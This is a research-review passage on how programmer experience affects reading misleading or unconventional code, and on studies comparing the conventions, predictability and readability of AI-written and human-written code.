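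In another experiment, an eye tracker recorded where nine beginners and ten experienced programmers looked. The beginners spread their attention fairly evenly, while the experienced programmers concentrated on the more informative parts. This focus saves time, but experts might miss an error in a part they rarely look at. Crosby and colleagues class keywords such as `BEGIN` and `END` as the least important parts of a program, and a missing `BEGIN` was one of the errors Gilmore and Green planted.

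Their remaining experiment may contain an accidental example of familiar-looking code that is wrong. Forty-five programmers rated how likely various lines were to come from a binary search, and they rated lines with meaningful names higher than the same lines with single-letter names. As printed, one of the higher-rated lines ends in `low := m + 1`, although the variable is `mid` everywhere else in the line. This may be only a misprint in the paper, and the participants weren't checking for errors.

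Susan Wiedenbeck tested false beacons directly in *The Initial Stage of Program Comprehension* (1991). The *Extended Online Appendix* describes her four experiments with novice and advanced programmers:

- The first compared programs that contained a beacon with programs in which she had disguised it.
- The second compared typical and untypical versions of a program.
- The third added a false beacon to some of the programs.
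- The fourth included faulty programs with lines missing, and asked people to explain anything that seemed wrong.

In the first three, people described what the program did, rated their confidence and recalled the code. Advanced programmers relied more on beacons than novices and made better use of them. False beacons tended to mislead programmers about what the program did. This effect was reported for programmers in general, so it doesn't show that false beacons harm advanced programmers more. Advanced programmers rely more on beacons, but they may also be better at correcting a mistaken first impression.

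Wiedenbeck concluded that beacons can lead people to study a program less closely and run less of it mentally. This would explain why a false beacon is more harmful than a missing one. Readers who find no beacon have to work out what the code does, while readers who see a false one get a wrong answer straight away and have less reason to keep studying the code.

Variable names show a similar contrast. Teasley found in 1994 that nonsense names made it harder for novices to grasp what a program was for, but had no effect on experienced programmers. The `Max` example suggests that names carrying the wrong information can still mislead experts.

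Experts can also do worse than novices even when the code isn't misleading. In *When Novices Surpass Experts* (1984), Adelson gave both groups a program, or a flowchart of it, to study. The flowcharts were either abstract, describing what the program did, or concrete, describing how it worked. She concluded that experts form abstract representations and novices form concrete ones. The novices did better on questions about detail.

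This matters for debugging because errors are often in the details. An expert who remembers that a program sorts a list may not remember whether its loop stops at the last entry or the one before it. But Adelson's participants answered questions after studying the program, while someone debugging can usually reread the line. So her result is stronger evidence about what experts remember than about which errors they would miss.

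### Python programs that violate expectations

In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine tested several kinds of unusual but working code on the same 162 people, 130 of whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. On average, the participants had programmed for 6.9 years and used Python for 2.0 years, but 94 had used it for a year or less.

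Each person saw ten short programs and predicted exactly what each would print. Programmers do the same when they run code mentally to find a bug, though the task itself wasn't error finding. Each program had two or three versions, and each person saw one version of each. Of the 1,602 answers, 1,007 were perfect, and people with more years of Python gave perfect answers more often.

The effect of experience varied from program to program. The table shows six of them.

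| What was unusual or misleading | Effect of more experience |
|---|---|
| The last step ignores the results of the steps before it | More errors of one particular kind |
| `+` adds numbers twice and then joins two pieces of text | Slower answers, with no clear loss of accuracy |
| The program defines its functions in a different order from their use | Less slowing |
| Functions called `add_1` and `twice` leave the number unchanged | Fewer errors |
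| Two blank lines separate the last line of a loop from the rest | No clear difference |
| A loop that normally multiplies or adds up numbers has an odd starting value | No clear difference |

The first of these programs prints filtered versions of two lists, then prints the numbers that the original lists have in common, which are 8, 9 and 0. In 22% of the answers, people gave only 8, the one number that the filtered lists share. They had apparently assumed that the last step would use the results just calculated.

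People with more Python experience made this mistake more often. The published odds imply that about 12% of people with no Python experience would make it, compared with 21% of those with two years' experience and 45% of those with five. The last figure is uncertain because most participants had far less than five years' experience.

The program with misleading function names shows the opposite effect. Slightly shortened, one version was:

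```
def add_1(num):
    num = num + 1
def twice(num):
    num = num * 2
added = 4
add_1(added)
twice(added)
add_1(added)
twice(added)
print added
```

The program prints 4, because each function changes only its own copy of the number and never returns the result. The names act as false beacons, and a reader who trusts them will calculate 5, 10, 11 and 22. About half of the participants answered wrongly, but the odds of answering 22 fell by about 29% with each year of Python experience.

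Experience probably helped here because experienced Python programmers have met this mistake before. Hansen and colleagues suggest that experience protects people when it has given them a reason to watch for a particular kind of error, and may harm them when it hasn't. The effect of reordering function definitions fits this explanation too, because real programs often define functions out of order. Reordering slowed people with no Python experience by about 21 seconds, but the delay shrank by about seven seconds per year of experience, so it would disappear after about three years.

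The program with odd starting values is especially interesting given the averaging experiment, in which 41 of 44 students failed to supply the starting value of −1. Hansen and colleagues expected experienced programmers to overlook the odd values and give the usual results, but found no sign of this. Scores were lowest for the conventional version, probably because it required people to multiply 1 by 2, 3 and 4, while a starting value of 0 made the product 0.

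The students in the averaging experiment had to supply a starting value that they couldn't see, whereas Hansen's participants could read theirs. An unusual value may do little harm when it is on the page and the reader has to use it.

All the evidence about particular programs is tentative. If Hansen and colleagues tested the effects of version, experience and their combination on scores, times and common mistakes in all ten programs, they ran 90 tests. Four or five would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The finding that experience increased errors in the list program is significant only at that level. The text gives it as p < 0.5, which must be a misprint, since the results table marks it as significant.

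### Confusing constructs and improbable code

Blank lines and misleading names affect how people read a whole program. In 2017, Gopstein and colleagues studied smaller sources of trouble, short patterns they called atoms of confusion. Computers run these patterns correctly, but they found that people misread them more often than equivalent code without them. In C, for example, `b = a++` gives `b` the old value of `a` and then increases `a` by one.

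*Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) reports an experiment that combined eye tracking with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Participants took an average of 12.2 seconds to understand code with an atom of confusion and 11.2 seconds to understand clean code, a difference of about 8% in the statistical model. Participants rated 82% of the confusing examples as easy, compared with 86% of the clean ones.

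Brain recordings for confusing and clean code differed from about 390 to 660 milliseconds after a person first looked at the relevant place. The difference resembles the brain's response to an unexpected but plausible word in a sentence, according to *Fixation-related potentials*. People therefore seem to register a small oddity within a second of seeing it, even though they mostly consider the code easy.

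In 2020, Casalnuovo and colleagues tested whether code to which a statistical language model assigns low probability is also harder for people. They compared fragments with the same meaning but different predictability, and people took longer to answer correctly about the less predictable ones. An earlier paper, *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019), found that swapping parts of expressions in Java programs generally made the code less predictable. Programmers evidently tend to write the more predictable of two equivalent forms, so readers get more practice with it.

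These averages across readers show that unusual code takes somewhat more time, but not whether experts lose more or less time than novices.

Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations in form*, examined skill by recording brain activity while 62 Python programmers of varying ability read lines of code. Some lines broke Python's grammar, and others were grammatical but implausible in meaning. In studies of ordinary language, grammatical errors typically produce a response called the P600 about 600 milliseconds after a word, and words with an unexpected meaning produce one called the N400 at about 400 milliseconds. Kuo and Prat found both responses to code.

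Kuo and Prat report that more skilled programmers' brain responses were more sensitive to errors of form. This is encouraging, but computers already report most grammatical errors before or when they run a program. A line that is grammatical but does the wrong thing is more likely to go unnoticed, and the reported link with skill is for errors of form. A brain response also does not show that a programmer would notice an error and know how to correct it.

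### When an odd line works as a warning

Together, these experiments suggest that a broken convention can help an expert find an error if the break is in one place and the code around it is familiar. According to Détienne, readers who recognise a plan can then check whether the values in the code fit it, for example whether a counter starts at zero. They can also check whether separate plans interfere with each other, as when a loop counts the marker that ends its input.

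A reader can make the first check almost as soon as they see the line. If everything nearby fits a familiar plan and one value doesn't, that value stands out. Experienced programmers may have noticed a mismatch of this kind when `+` changed from adding numbers to joining text, since they took longer to answer but were not clearly less accurate. Hansen and colleagues think the earlier additions had led the programmers to expect another. The two explanations are compatible, because a reader has to expect an addition to be surprised by its absence.

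The second check takes more work, and there may be no single line that prompts it. In the program with two lists, each line is ordinary, but the last step unusually goes back to the original lists. A reader will see this only by checking which lists that step uses. Experienced programmers had a strong expectation about the program as a whole, and no odd line made them doubt it.

The averaging experiment is evidence against relying too much on such warnings, because most of the students answered wrongly despite the odd starting total just above the gap. But they had no reason to suspect a trap, whereas someone debugging knows that something is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting the same error in programs with different numbers of harmless oddities and asking experts and novices to find it.

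An odd line is also a less useful warning when the program contains many other odd lines. Suppose an error makes one line look unusual, and a reader checks all the unusual lines in random order. If there is one other unusual line, the reader will find the error after 1.5 checks on average. If there are 39 others, it will take 20.5. Scrambled code is an extreme case, because almost every line is out of place and the reader can't use a line's position to form expectations that an error would violate. And if the faulty line looks conventional, checking the unusual lines won't find it.

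## Whether AI-written code follows human conventions

AI-written code seems to follow conventions of naming and layout at least as closely as human code does. But its functions are more repetitive, and some contain unnecessary variables, comments or branches. It is harder to tell how often AI code uses the plans that experienced programmers expect, because most studies measure statistical properties of code, which give only indirect evidence about its methods. One unusually large statistical study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with AI versions of the same functions.

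### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Researchers call code natural if a statistical language model trained on other code can predict it well. Improta and colleagues used n-gram models, which estimate the probability of the next token from the few tokens before it. A token is a word, number or symbol, and a 6-gram model uses the previous five.

If the model gave a token probability p, the token's surprise is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/8 gives three. Cross-entropy is the average surprise per token, and perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy. The next table applies this to two ways of starting a counter in Pascal, using invented probabilities and counting −1 as a single token.

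| Token | Bits in `Count := 0;` | Bits in `Count := -1;` |
|---|---|---|
| `Count` (probability 1/8) | 3 | 3 |
| `:=` (1/2) | 1 | 1 |
| Starting value (1/2 for 0, 1/128 for −1) | 1 | 7 |
| `;` (1/2) | 1 | 1 |
| **Cross-entropy** | **1.5** | **3** |
| **Perplexity** | **2.8** | **8** |

A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

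### Functions half the size

The human functions came from about 34,000 public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each had a short description of what it did. AI models wrote their own versions from these descriptions, and in most cases were also given the function's name and parameters. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote versions in Python, Java and C. An early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo, also wrote versions in Python and Java, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B wrote versions in C.

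The table shows the average size of the functions and their cyclomatic complexity, which for a single function is the number of decision points plus one.

| | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, human | 12.8 | 14.1 | 26.4 |
| Lines, AI | 6.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, human | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, AI | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones. Their average branching was closer to three-fifths of the human level than to the half that Improta and colleagues report. The models differed a good deal. In C, gpt-oss came fairly close to the human level of branching (4.7), while DeepSeek-Coder averaged only 2.0.

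A shorter function isn't necessarily easier to follow, as the unplanlike averaging program showed. It may also do less. Improta and colleagues think the AI versions left out error handling, parameter checks and unusual cases. This is plausible, but they had no way to test whether so many functions did what their descriptions asked. Their procedure may also have exaggerated the difference in length, because they limited the models they ran to 512 tokens of output per function. This was enough for an average human function but not for the longest ones, which raise the human average.

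### How predictable each author's code is

Improta and colleagues analysed naturalness in four ways. They first measured how well a model trained on one author's code predicts other code by the same author. They treated all the human programmers as one author and each AI model as a separate author. For each author, they trained a model on 90% of the functions and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this ten times with a different 10% held back each time.

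They then did the same with masked code, in which a placeholder such as "variable" or "parameter" replaced every name and literal value, leaving only the code's structure.

| Author of the Python code | Bits per token, original names | Bits per token, names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Human programmers | 5.06 | 0.95 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 5.26 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 4.31 | 0.75 |

With the original names, gpt-3.5-turbo's Python was slightly less predictable than human Python. Masking names and values removed about four-fifths of the uncertainty in human Python. After masking, human code was less predictable than every model's code in all three languages, though the gap was small in absolute terms, at 0.13 to 0.20 bits per token in Python.

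However, this compares single AI models with a large group of programmers. The human code came from thousands of projects whose programmers had different habits, so it would be less predictable than one model's code even if each programmer were as repetitive as the model. A fairer test would compare a model with individual programmers.

Code that doesn't follow human conventions can also be very predictable to a model trained on the same author's code. If an AI model always started its counters at −1, its code would score well on predictability, but an experienced reader would keep expecting 0.

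### How well human code predicts AI code

The third analysis comes closer to a human reader's position, because it tests a model trained on one author's code on the code of another. The fourth uses these results to work out how far apart the authors are. If H(A→B) is the cross-entropy when a model trained on A's code predicts B's, the distance between A and B is

½ [(H(A→B) − H(A→A)) + (H(B→A) − H(B→B))].

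The distance between two authors is the average number of extra bits per token that the models need for the other author's code. When Improta and colleagues grouped the authors by this distance, the three AI models formed one group, separate from the human programmers, in every language. The groups were about 1.3 bits apart in Python and Java and 2.0 in C.

Models trained on AI code predicted human code badly, with a perplexity of 88 to 89 in Python. The reverse direction matters more for human readers. Improta and colleagues write that models trained on human code predicted AI code with a "substantially lower penalty", and the distances they report allow a rough estimate of how much lower.

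In Python, the AI-trained models needed about 6.5 bits per token for human code, 1.4 more than the human-trained model needed. A distance of 1.3 means the extra bits in the two directions add up to 2.6, so for AI code the human-trained model must have needed about 1.2 bits more than models trained on the same AI's code. Those models needed roughly 4.8 bits, so the human-trained model needed about 6, a perplexity of around 60. The table gives the same perplexity estimate for each language, averaged over the three AI models. The estimate could easily be off by ten in Python or C, and by somewhat less in Java.

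| Perplexity | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-trained model on new human code | 33 | 20 | 24 |
| Human-trained model on AI code (estimate) | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| AI-trained models on human code | 88–89 | 45–55 | 96–143 |

AI code therefore seems to be less predictable than other human code to a model trained only on human code. For C, this conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate, because Improta and colleagues report that each model predicted new code by the author whose code it was trained on better than code by anyone else.

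This result probably overstates how unusual AI code is. The average Python repository supplied 23 functions, so a random split would put functions from the same project in both the training and the test data. The human-trained model would then have already seen many of the names in the human code it was tested on. The analysis also used the original names, which account for most of the bits. The model may have had trouble mainly with predicting the names in AI code, and the code's structure may be quite ordinary. Testing the model on AI code with the names masked would show whether this is right.

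The asymmetry between the two directions also arose partly because AI functions were half as long, so the AI-trained models had only about half as much code to learn from. Another partial reason is that some code is easy for almost any model to predict. The model trained on gpt-3.5-turbo's Python had a perplexity of 38 on new code by gpt-3.5-turbo but only 31 on DeepSeek-Coder's, which is more repetitive.

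### How an n-gram model differs from a reader

Casalnuovo and colleagues found that code that is less predictable to a language model also slows human readers. But a 6-gram model predicts each token from only the previous five. Its predictions can reflect that `Count := ` usually comes before 0, but not that a loop counts its end marker or that a function called `Max` finds the smallest number. An experienced reader's plans cover these longer connections.

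Averages also hide the tokens that matter most to a reader. The shortened averaging program printed near the start of the report has 42 tokens, as Improta and colleagues count them. Suppose each of its two odd starting values added eight bits to the program's total. The average would rise by only 16 ÷ 42, or 0.38 bits per token, yet just three of 44 students could supply the program's missing line. The estimated gap between AI and human Python is more than twice as large, at about 0.9 bits per token, but it could come entirely from names that are unfamiliar but clear.

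The estimate for the human-trained model is therefore reasonable evidence that AI code differs on the surface from human code, but weak evidence that a human expert would find the AI code's plans unfamiliar.

### Names and single lines

The surface differences don't necessarily break any convention. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI solutions to Codeforces programming-contest problems with solutions people submitted before 2020. The AI models used longer names and more often wrote them in snake case (lower-case words joined by underscores, as in `max_length`). Most of the models also avoided single-letter variables and names ending in digits. Python's official style guide recommends snake case for variables and functions, so in this respect the AI code was more conventional than the human code.

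Contest programmers write in a hurry and have little reason to choose good names, which makes them easy to beat. But newer models also did well against code from real projects. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) studied five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and found that inconsistent style was a common problem in the less readable human functions but not in the less readable AI ones.

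A name can have the right form and still be vague or misleading, and AI code does worse here. Ye and colleagues noted about as many poor names in AI functions as in human ones, although they examined far fewer AI functions for problems. A well-formed but misleading name can act as a false beacon.

A single line of AI code can also look normal and be dangerous. In a command injection, an attacker makes a program run a system command of their choice, for example by typing it where the program expects a file name. The faulty line may look like any other line that runs a command. Improta and colleagues used a security checker that searches code for risky patterns, and in Python it reported about 13,400 possible command injections in gpt-3.5-turbo's functions and 2,200 in the human ones. Nobody checked how many of these an attacker could exploit.

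Individual lines of AI code are mostly conventional, and experienced readers should rarely find their syntax, layout or naming style strange. The larger risk is probably a line that looks conventional but is wrong. The statistical tools described above would not reliably distinguish such lines from correct ones. Improta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jesse and colleagues, which found that simple one-line bugs may be statistically as natural as their corrections.

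### Readability of whole functions

Ye and colleagues compared human and AI solutions to 2,735 Python tasks, 1,000 from real projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a site with practice problems. They scored the solutions with an automatic readability model they had developed on 360 pieces of code rated by people. The AI version scored higher in 57% of the comparisons on project code and 51% on LeetCode problems. The difference was statistically significant but small.

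These scores don't measure how well people understood the code. The best version of the readability model matched human judgements about 78% of the time. It used features such as line length, blank lines and the wording of names, so it could easily give a high score to a neatly written function that uses an odd method.

To see what was wrong with the less readable code, Ye and colleagues compared the human version with the most readable of the five AI versions for each of 1,000 tasks. The human version scored lower for readability in 733 cases and the AI version in 267. Two researchers looked for problems in the lower-scoring version of each pair. The table shows how often they found some of these problems. The percentages assume that the published counts cover all 1,000 pairs.

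| Problem | AI version scored lower (267) | Human version scored lower (733) |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive complexity | 48 (18%) | 41 (6%) |
| Redundant comments | 24 (9%) | 3 (under 1%) |
| Poor names | 21 (8%) | 22 (3%) |
| Inconsistent style | 15 (6%) | 58 (8%) |
| Missing comments | 10 (4%) | 60 (8%) |

Human code tended to lack explanation, while AI code tended to include too much. Ye and colleagues also found three problems in the AI code that were not on their original list. Some functions called unfamiliar libraries without explanation, some had several variables that did the same job, and some had blank lines that didn't separate anything. The blank lines are probably harmless, since Hansen and colleagues found no clear effect of adding them.

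The extra variables, comments and branches matter more, because they break the rule of discourse that programs contain only necessary code. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, the comment "Check if the number is greater than 0" appears directly above `if x > 0:`. Reading that comment takes only a second. An unnecessary variable or branch can hinder a reader much more, as the pointless starting value in Soloway and Ehrlich's square-root program hindered advanced programmers.

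The older models in Improta and colleagues' study also broke the same rule by often writing functions with parameters they never used. Automatic checks found about 27,000 unused parameters in the human Python functions, 33,000 in gpt-3.5-turbo's, 112,000 in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 in Qwen2.5-Coder's. Someone who sees an unused parameter called `timeout` will wrongly expect the function to stop after a certain time. But the experiment encouraged this fault, because the models usually had to keep the human function's parameters even if their simpler version didn't need them.

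Among human functions of similar length, those with a less predictable structure had slightly more warnings from the automatic checks. In Python, the relationship was reversed for DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder (correlations of −0.18 and −0.14), whose more predictable functions had more warnings. Improta and colleagues attribute this to boilerplate that repeats the same faults. The correlations are small, but they are another reason not to treat predictability as a sign of quality.

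### Why some AI functions are short and others too complex

Ye and colleagues found that excessive complexity was the most common problem in AI code, yet Improta and colleagues found that AI functions were much shorter and simpler than human ones. The findings differ partly because Ye and colleagues counted problems only in AI versions that had already scored lower than their human counterparts, so their figures don't measure how complex the average AI function is.

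The task matters too. Xu and colleagues found that on contest problems, all the models they tested wrote Python with higher cyclomatic complexity than the human solutions. In C and C++, all but one wrote code with lower complexity. A contest solution does one well-defined job, so it has little error handling for an AI model to leave out, and experienced competitors know how to write very compact Python.

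Newer models may also write longer functions. Improta and colleagues gave 600 of their tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. On average, its functions had 99% as many lines as the human versions in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The checks found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. The defects were of broadly similar kinds, and the model's code did not have the excess of boilerplate faults.

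This is good evidence that halving the length isn't a fixed property of AI code, but the contrast with the older models is probably too sharp. The 600 tasks came from a set on which at least two older models had each produced three or more warnings, which requires a certain amount of code. Opus 4.8 also had no limits on its output. Improta and colleagues did not measure the naturalness of its code, so it isn't known whether its structure is as repetitive as that of the older models' code.

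### Variation between runs

A reader can get used to a colleague's odd habits if they are consistent. AI models may be harder to get used to, because the same request can produce different programs. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, gave each programming task to a model five times. They broke the resulting programs into small pieces of syntax, such as an assignment or a loop with its parts, and compared how often each piece occurred from one program to the next.

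Song and colleagues compared five Python programs for the same task. Ignoring names and values, the programs scored between 0.94 and 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical frequencies. They scored only 0.43 to 0.61 on a standard measure of overlap in wording. Song and colleagues concluded that the structure was broadly stable while details varied.

The structural score is hard to interpret without a comparison and doesn't show that the five programs used the same plan, because unrelated Python programs also share many small pieces of syntax. The programs also varied in correctness. For one model, a single attempt passed the tests 37% of the time, but at least one of the five attempts passed on 52% of the tasks. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

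Whole functions written by AI are usually about as readable as human ones by automatic measures, but they have more repetitive structures and more unnecessary parts. Experts would probably keep much of their advantage on them, because repetitive code lets them use familiar patterns often. But none of these studies identified the plans in the AI functions, as Soloway and colleagues did for students' averaging programs. A researcher could do this by asking current models for the same program and counting how many use a typical loop and typical starting values.

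### Changes to real repositories

A function can follow general coding conventions and still not fit the project it is added to. The project may already have a function for the same job, handle errors in its own way, or avoid a library that the new code uses. The project's maintainers know these local conventions and expect new code to follow them.

Improta and colleagues' main comparison can't show whether AI code follows a project's conventions, because the models never saw the surrounding projects. One of their results shows how much this matters. Python programmers put an underscore before a name to mark it as internal, meaning that code elsewhere shouldn't normally use it. The checks found about 202,000 outside uses of these internal names in the human functions, but only about 7,000 in gpt-3.5-turbo's. The human programmers knew their projects and evidently relied on the inner workings,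 while the model had only a description and mostly couldn't. Qwen2.5-Coder's functions had about 106,000 such uses, perhaps because it guessed at internal names or had seen some of the projects in training.

Ye and colleagues' finding that AI-written functions rarely contain duplicated code has the same limitation. They noted duplication in only two of the AI functions they examined, but they looked at each function by itself. A function with no internal repetition may still duplicate one in another file.

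Coding agents, which can read a project's files before changing them, should do better. Xu and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. When they gave a model a working human solution to revise, the result resembled the original much more than a solution written from scratch did. The revised Python programs scored between 0.50 and 0.85 on a measure of word similarity, where 1 means the same mix of words, and the new ones scored between 0.21 and 0.27. A model that edits existing code therefore keeps many of its names and expressions. It may reuse fewer when it adds a new file, because it has nothing to copy unless it looks elsewhere in the project.

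Researchers have begun to study AI-written changes to real repositories. Improta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, *Debt behind the AI boom*, which found that AI-authored changes routinely introduced errors, security problems and signs of poor structure, many of which were never fixed. Mao and colleagues (2026) examined the size of AI-written changes and what happened to them later. They had to infer which code was AI-written, so they may have counted some human code as AI code and vice versa. Neither the number of problems nor the size of a change shows whether the new code suits its project, because a change can contain an error and still look just like the code around it, or fit badly without containing one.

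Projects' conventions may be moving towards those of AI models. Xu and colleagues studied about 22,000 repositories linked to scientific papers and found that the share of Python function names in snake case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the trends they studied had started before AI coding tools became common. The rise may also come from AI-written code in the repositories rather than from a change in how people write. Either way, programmers who work with such code will see more of the style that AI models prefer, and it should gradually become more familiar to them.

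How well agents follow a project's own conventions is therefore still uncertain, and results for single functions are a poor guide. Researchers could test this more directly with the methods in this section. They could train a language model on a project's existing code and compare how well it predicts later changes by agents and by the project's regular programmers. They could also count how often each group duplicates an existing function.

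## People reading and changing AI-written code

Developers seem to extend someone else's code about as well whether or not that person used an AI assistant to write it. The evidence is one fairly small experiment with mostly professional developers, so it can't show whether experts keep their advantage over novices.

If AI-written code breaks the plans that experienced programmers know, their advantage over novices in reading it should shrink. If the code instead keeps those plans but has errors hidden under them, experienced programmers should read it quickly but miss the errors they don't expect.

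### Extending someone else's code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for the next developer to change. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, about half added a feature to the recipe search, with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. Forty got AI-assisted code and 35 got unassisted code.

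| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min | .56 |
| Mean code quality (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | .24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | .49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | .37 |

The quality score comes from a tool that deducts points for "code smells", patterns that tend to make code hard to change. Test coverage is the share of the code's lines that the automated tests run.

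None of the differences is significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only large ones. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75. That gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and only a 57% chance of detecting one of half a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion time runs from 90 minutes less on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes more, or from 52% less to 22% more than the 173 minutes for unassisted code. This makes it unlikely that AI-assisted code takes twice as long to extend, but it could easily take 10% or 20% longer.

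The completion times are also noisy. Almost half of the participants didn't finish in one sitting, and Borg and colleagues replaced many of the recorded times with people's own estimates. Some participants spent hours setting up their computers or learning the Java framework. The times also exclude developers who gave up, and only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. But the researchers invited three people for nearly every first-phase solution, so the 40 and 35 completions in the two groups suggest that similar proportions dropped out of each.

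A more serious limit is that both groups mostly read the same human-written code. The original application had about 2,500 lines, and a typical first-phase solution added 120 to 170. The AI-assisted additions weren't purely AI-written either. Of the 39 AI-assisted solutions, 17 came from people who used the assistant for almost every statement and 12 from people who used it only sometimes. The study took place in late 2024, before most developers used agents that can write a whole feature on their own.

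Developers with an AI assistant more often wrote the search as a chain of operations inside a single method, while those without one more often split it into small methods. When other developers later added a search by cost, 55% of those with AI-assisted code made an already complex method more complex, compared with 31% of those with unassisted code. They seem to have understood the structure well enough to extend it, though not always to improve it.

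Borg and colleagues suggest that AI assistants steer code towards standard constructions with fewer surprises, which would help the next reader. This would fit the second prediction, because such code keeps to familiar plans. Their evidence for the suggestion is weak. In one analysis, code that habitual AI users had written with an assistant later scored about 0.1 points higher for quality, which doesn't show that readers found it familiar.

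The analysis also doesn't show how the effect depended on the second developer's experience. The statistical model adjusts for the first developer's Java skill but relies on random assignment to balance the second developer's skill. That keeps the comparison of the two kinds of code fair, but the average could have stayed the same if AI-assisted code had slowed experts and helped beginners. Also, some of the Java beginners were experienced developers who normally used other languages.

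### Finding planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured understanding by how well people found errors. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three short Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one alone, solved another with an AI chat model, and only read the description of the third.

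The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They might turn a plus into a minus, reverse a condition or make a number too large by one. Participants hadn't known they would later have to find errors in the code.

| Code | Errors found | Average time | Wrongly marked places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 124 of 140 (89%) | 2 min 3 s | 3 |
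| Written with AI | 112 of 140 (80%) | 2 min 33 s | 4 |
| Not seen before | 117 of 175 (67%) | 4 min 8 s | 17 |

The difference between the first two rows may come from participants' memory of the code, and not from anything in AI code that makes it harder to check than human code. The participants had written one solution themselves and only partly written the other. They said that they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, against 34% in the code they had produced with AI.

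The third row doesn't separate human from AI code either. An AI model had generated the unseen solutions for two of the three tasks, and the other solution came from a widely used Java library. Most of the gap between the second and third rows is therefore a difference between AI code people had helped produce and AI code they hadn't. Comparing the library code with the AI code wouldn't help much, because they solve different tasks.

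The experiment does show that taking part in the writing matters. Oertel and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood their solutions less well. They also cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues with 54 students, in which those who built a website with a coding agent did much worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

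Oertel and colleagues recorded experience but didn't test whether it mattered more for one kind of code than another. Each extra point of self-rated programming skill, on a five-point scale, was associated with 37% less time per error found. At the same level of skill, each extra year of professional experience was associated with 5% more time. These are averages over all three kinds of code, so they can't show whether skilled people had a smaller advantage on AI code.

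The interviews provide limited evidence about expectations. Eight participants, mostly less experienced ones, said the AI code was harder because it differed from what they expected, for example by using unfamiliar functions or very compact syntax. If the first prediction is right, experts should complain of this more than novices. But the novices may have been struggling with language features they hadn't learned yet, rather than with code that broke a plan they knew. Another participant said human code was usually easier to understand and gave the unseen code as an example, although an AI model had generated it.

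In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood AI-generated code in only 52 of 160 tasks, or about a third. Even when they had understood the description of the problem, they understood the code only 42% of the time. Half of the tasks contained faulty code, and the beginners did worse on those. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022), an experiment with 21 students, found that code written with the assistant Copilot was about as readable as code written by pairs of human programmers. Because both studies tested less experienced readers, neither can show what happens to an expert's advantage.

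### The effect of an AI label

People may read code differently just because they believe an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect with an eye tracker. Thirty-two practitioners, with an average of seven years' experience, reviewed four Python files. Human programmers had written all the code before late 2021, but labels falsely presented some parts as AI-generated and gave an invented prompt. Other participants saw the same parts without labels.

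Participants looked longer at labelled code. On one 25-line piece, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations didn't change, which suggests they didn't read the code in finer detail. They may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, since 14 people said they had used the prompt in their review.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score whether people found them, so their study can't show whether the extra time helped. Their model of viewing time allows for differences between individuals but has no term for years of experience.

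The interviews suggest that labeling code as human-written or AI-written can change what readers infer from its oddities. One game developer said that strangely complex code by a human probably has a reason, because someone went to the trouble of writing it, but that in an AI-written function it just looks strange. The convention that programs contain only necessary code depends on readers trusting that the code was written for a reason. A reader who expects pointless code from an AI model is less likely to be misled by an unnecessary check for negative numbers, but may also ignore a necessary one.

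Labels can also affect which errors people look for. Participants who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors in the labelled code and looked more for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. If experienced reviewers trust AI to get the logic right, they could miss the errors that the second prediction is about. But these are participants' own accounts, and eye movements didn't differ consistently between those who said they had changed their criteria and those who said they hadn't.

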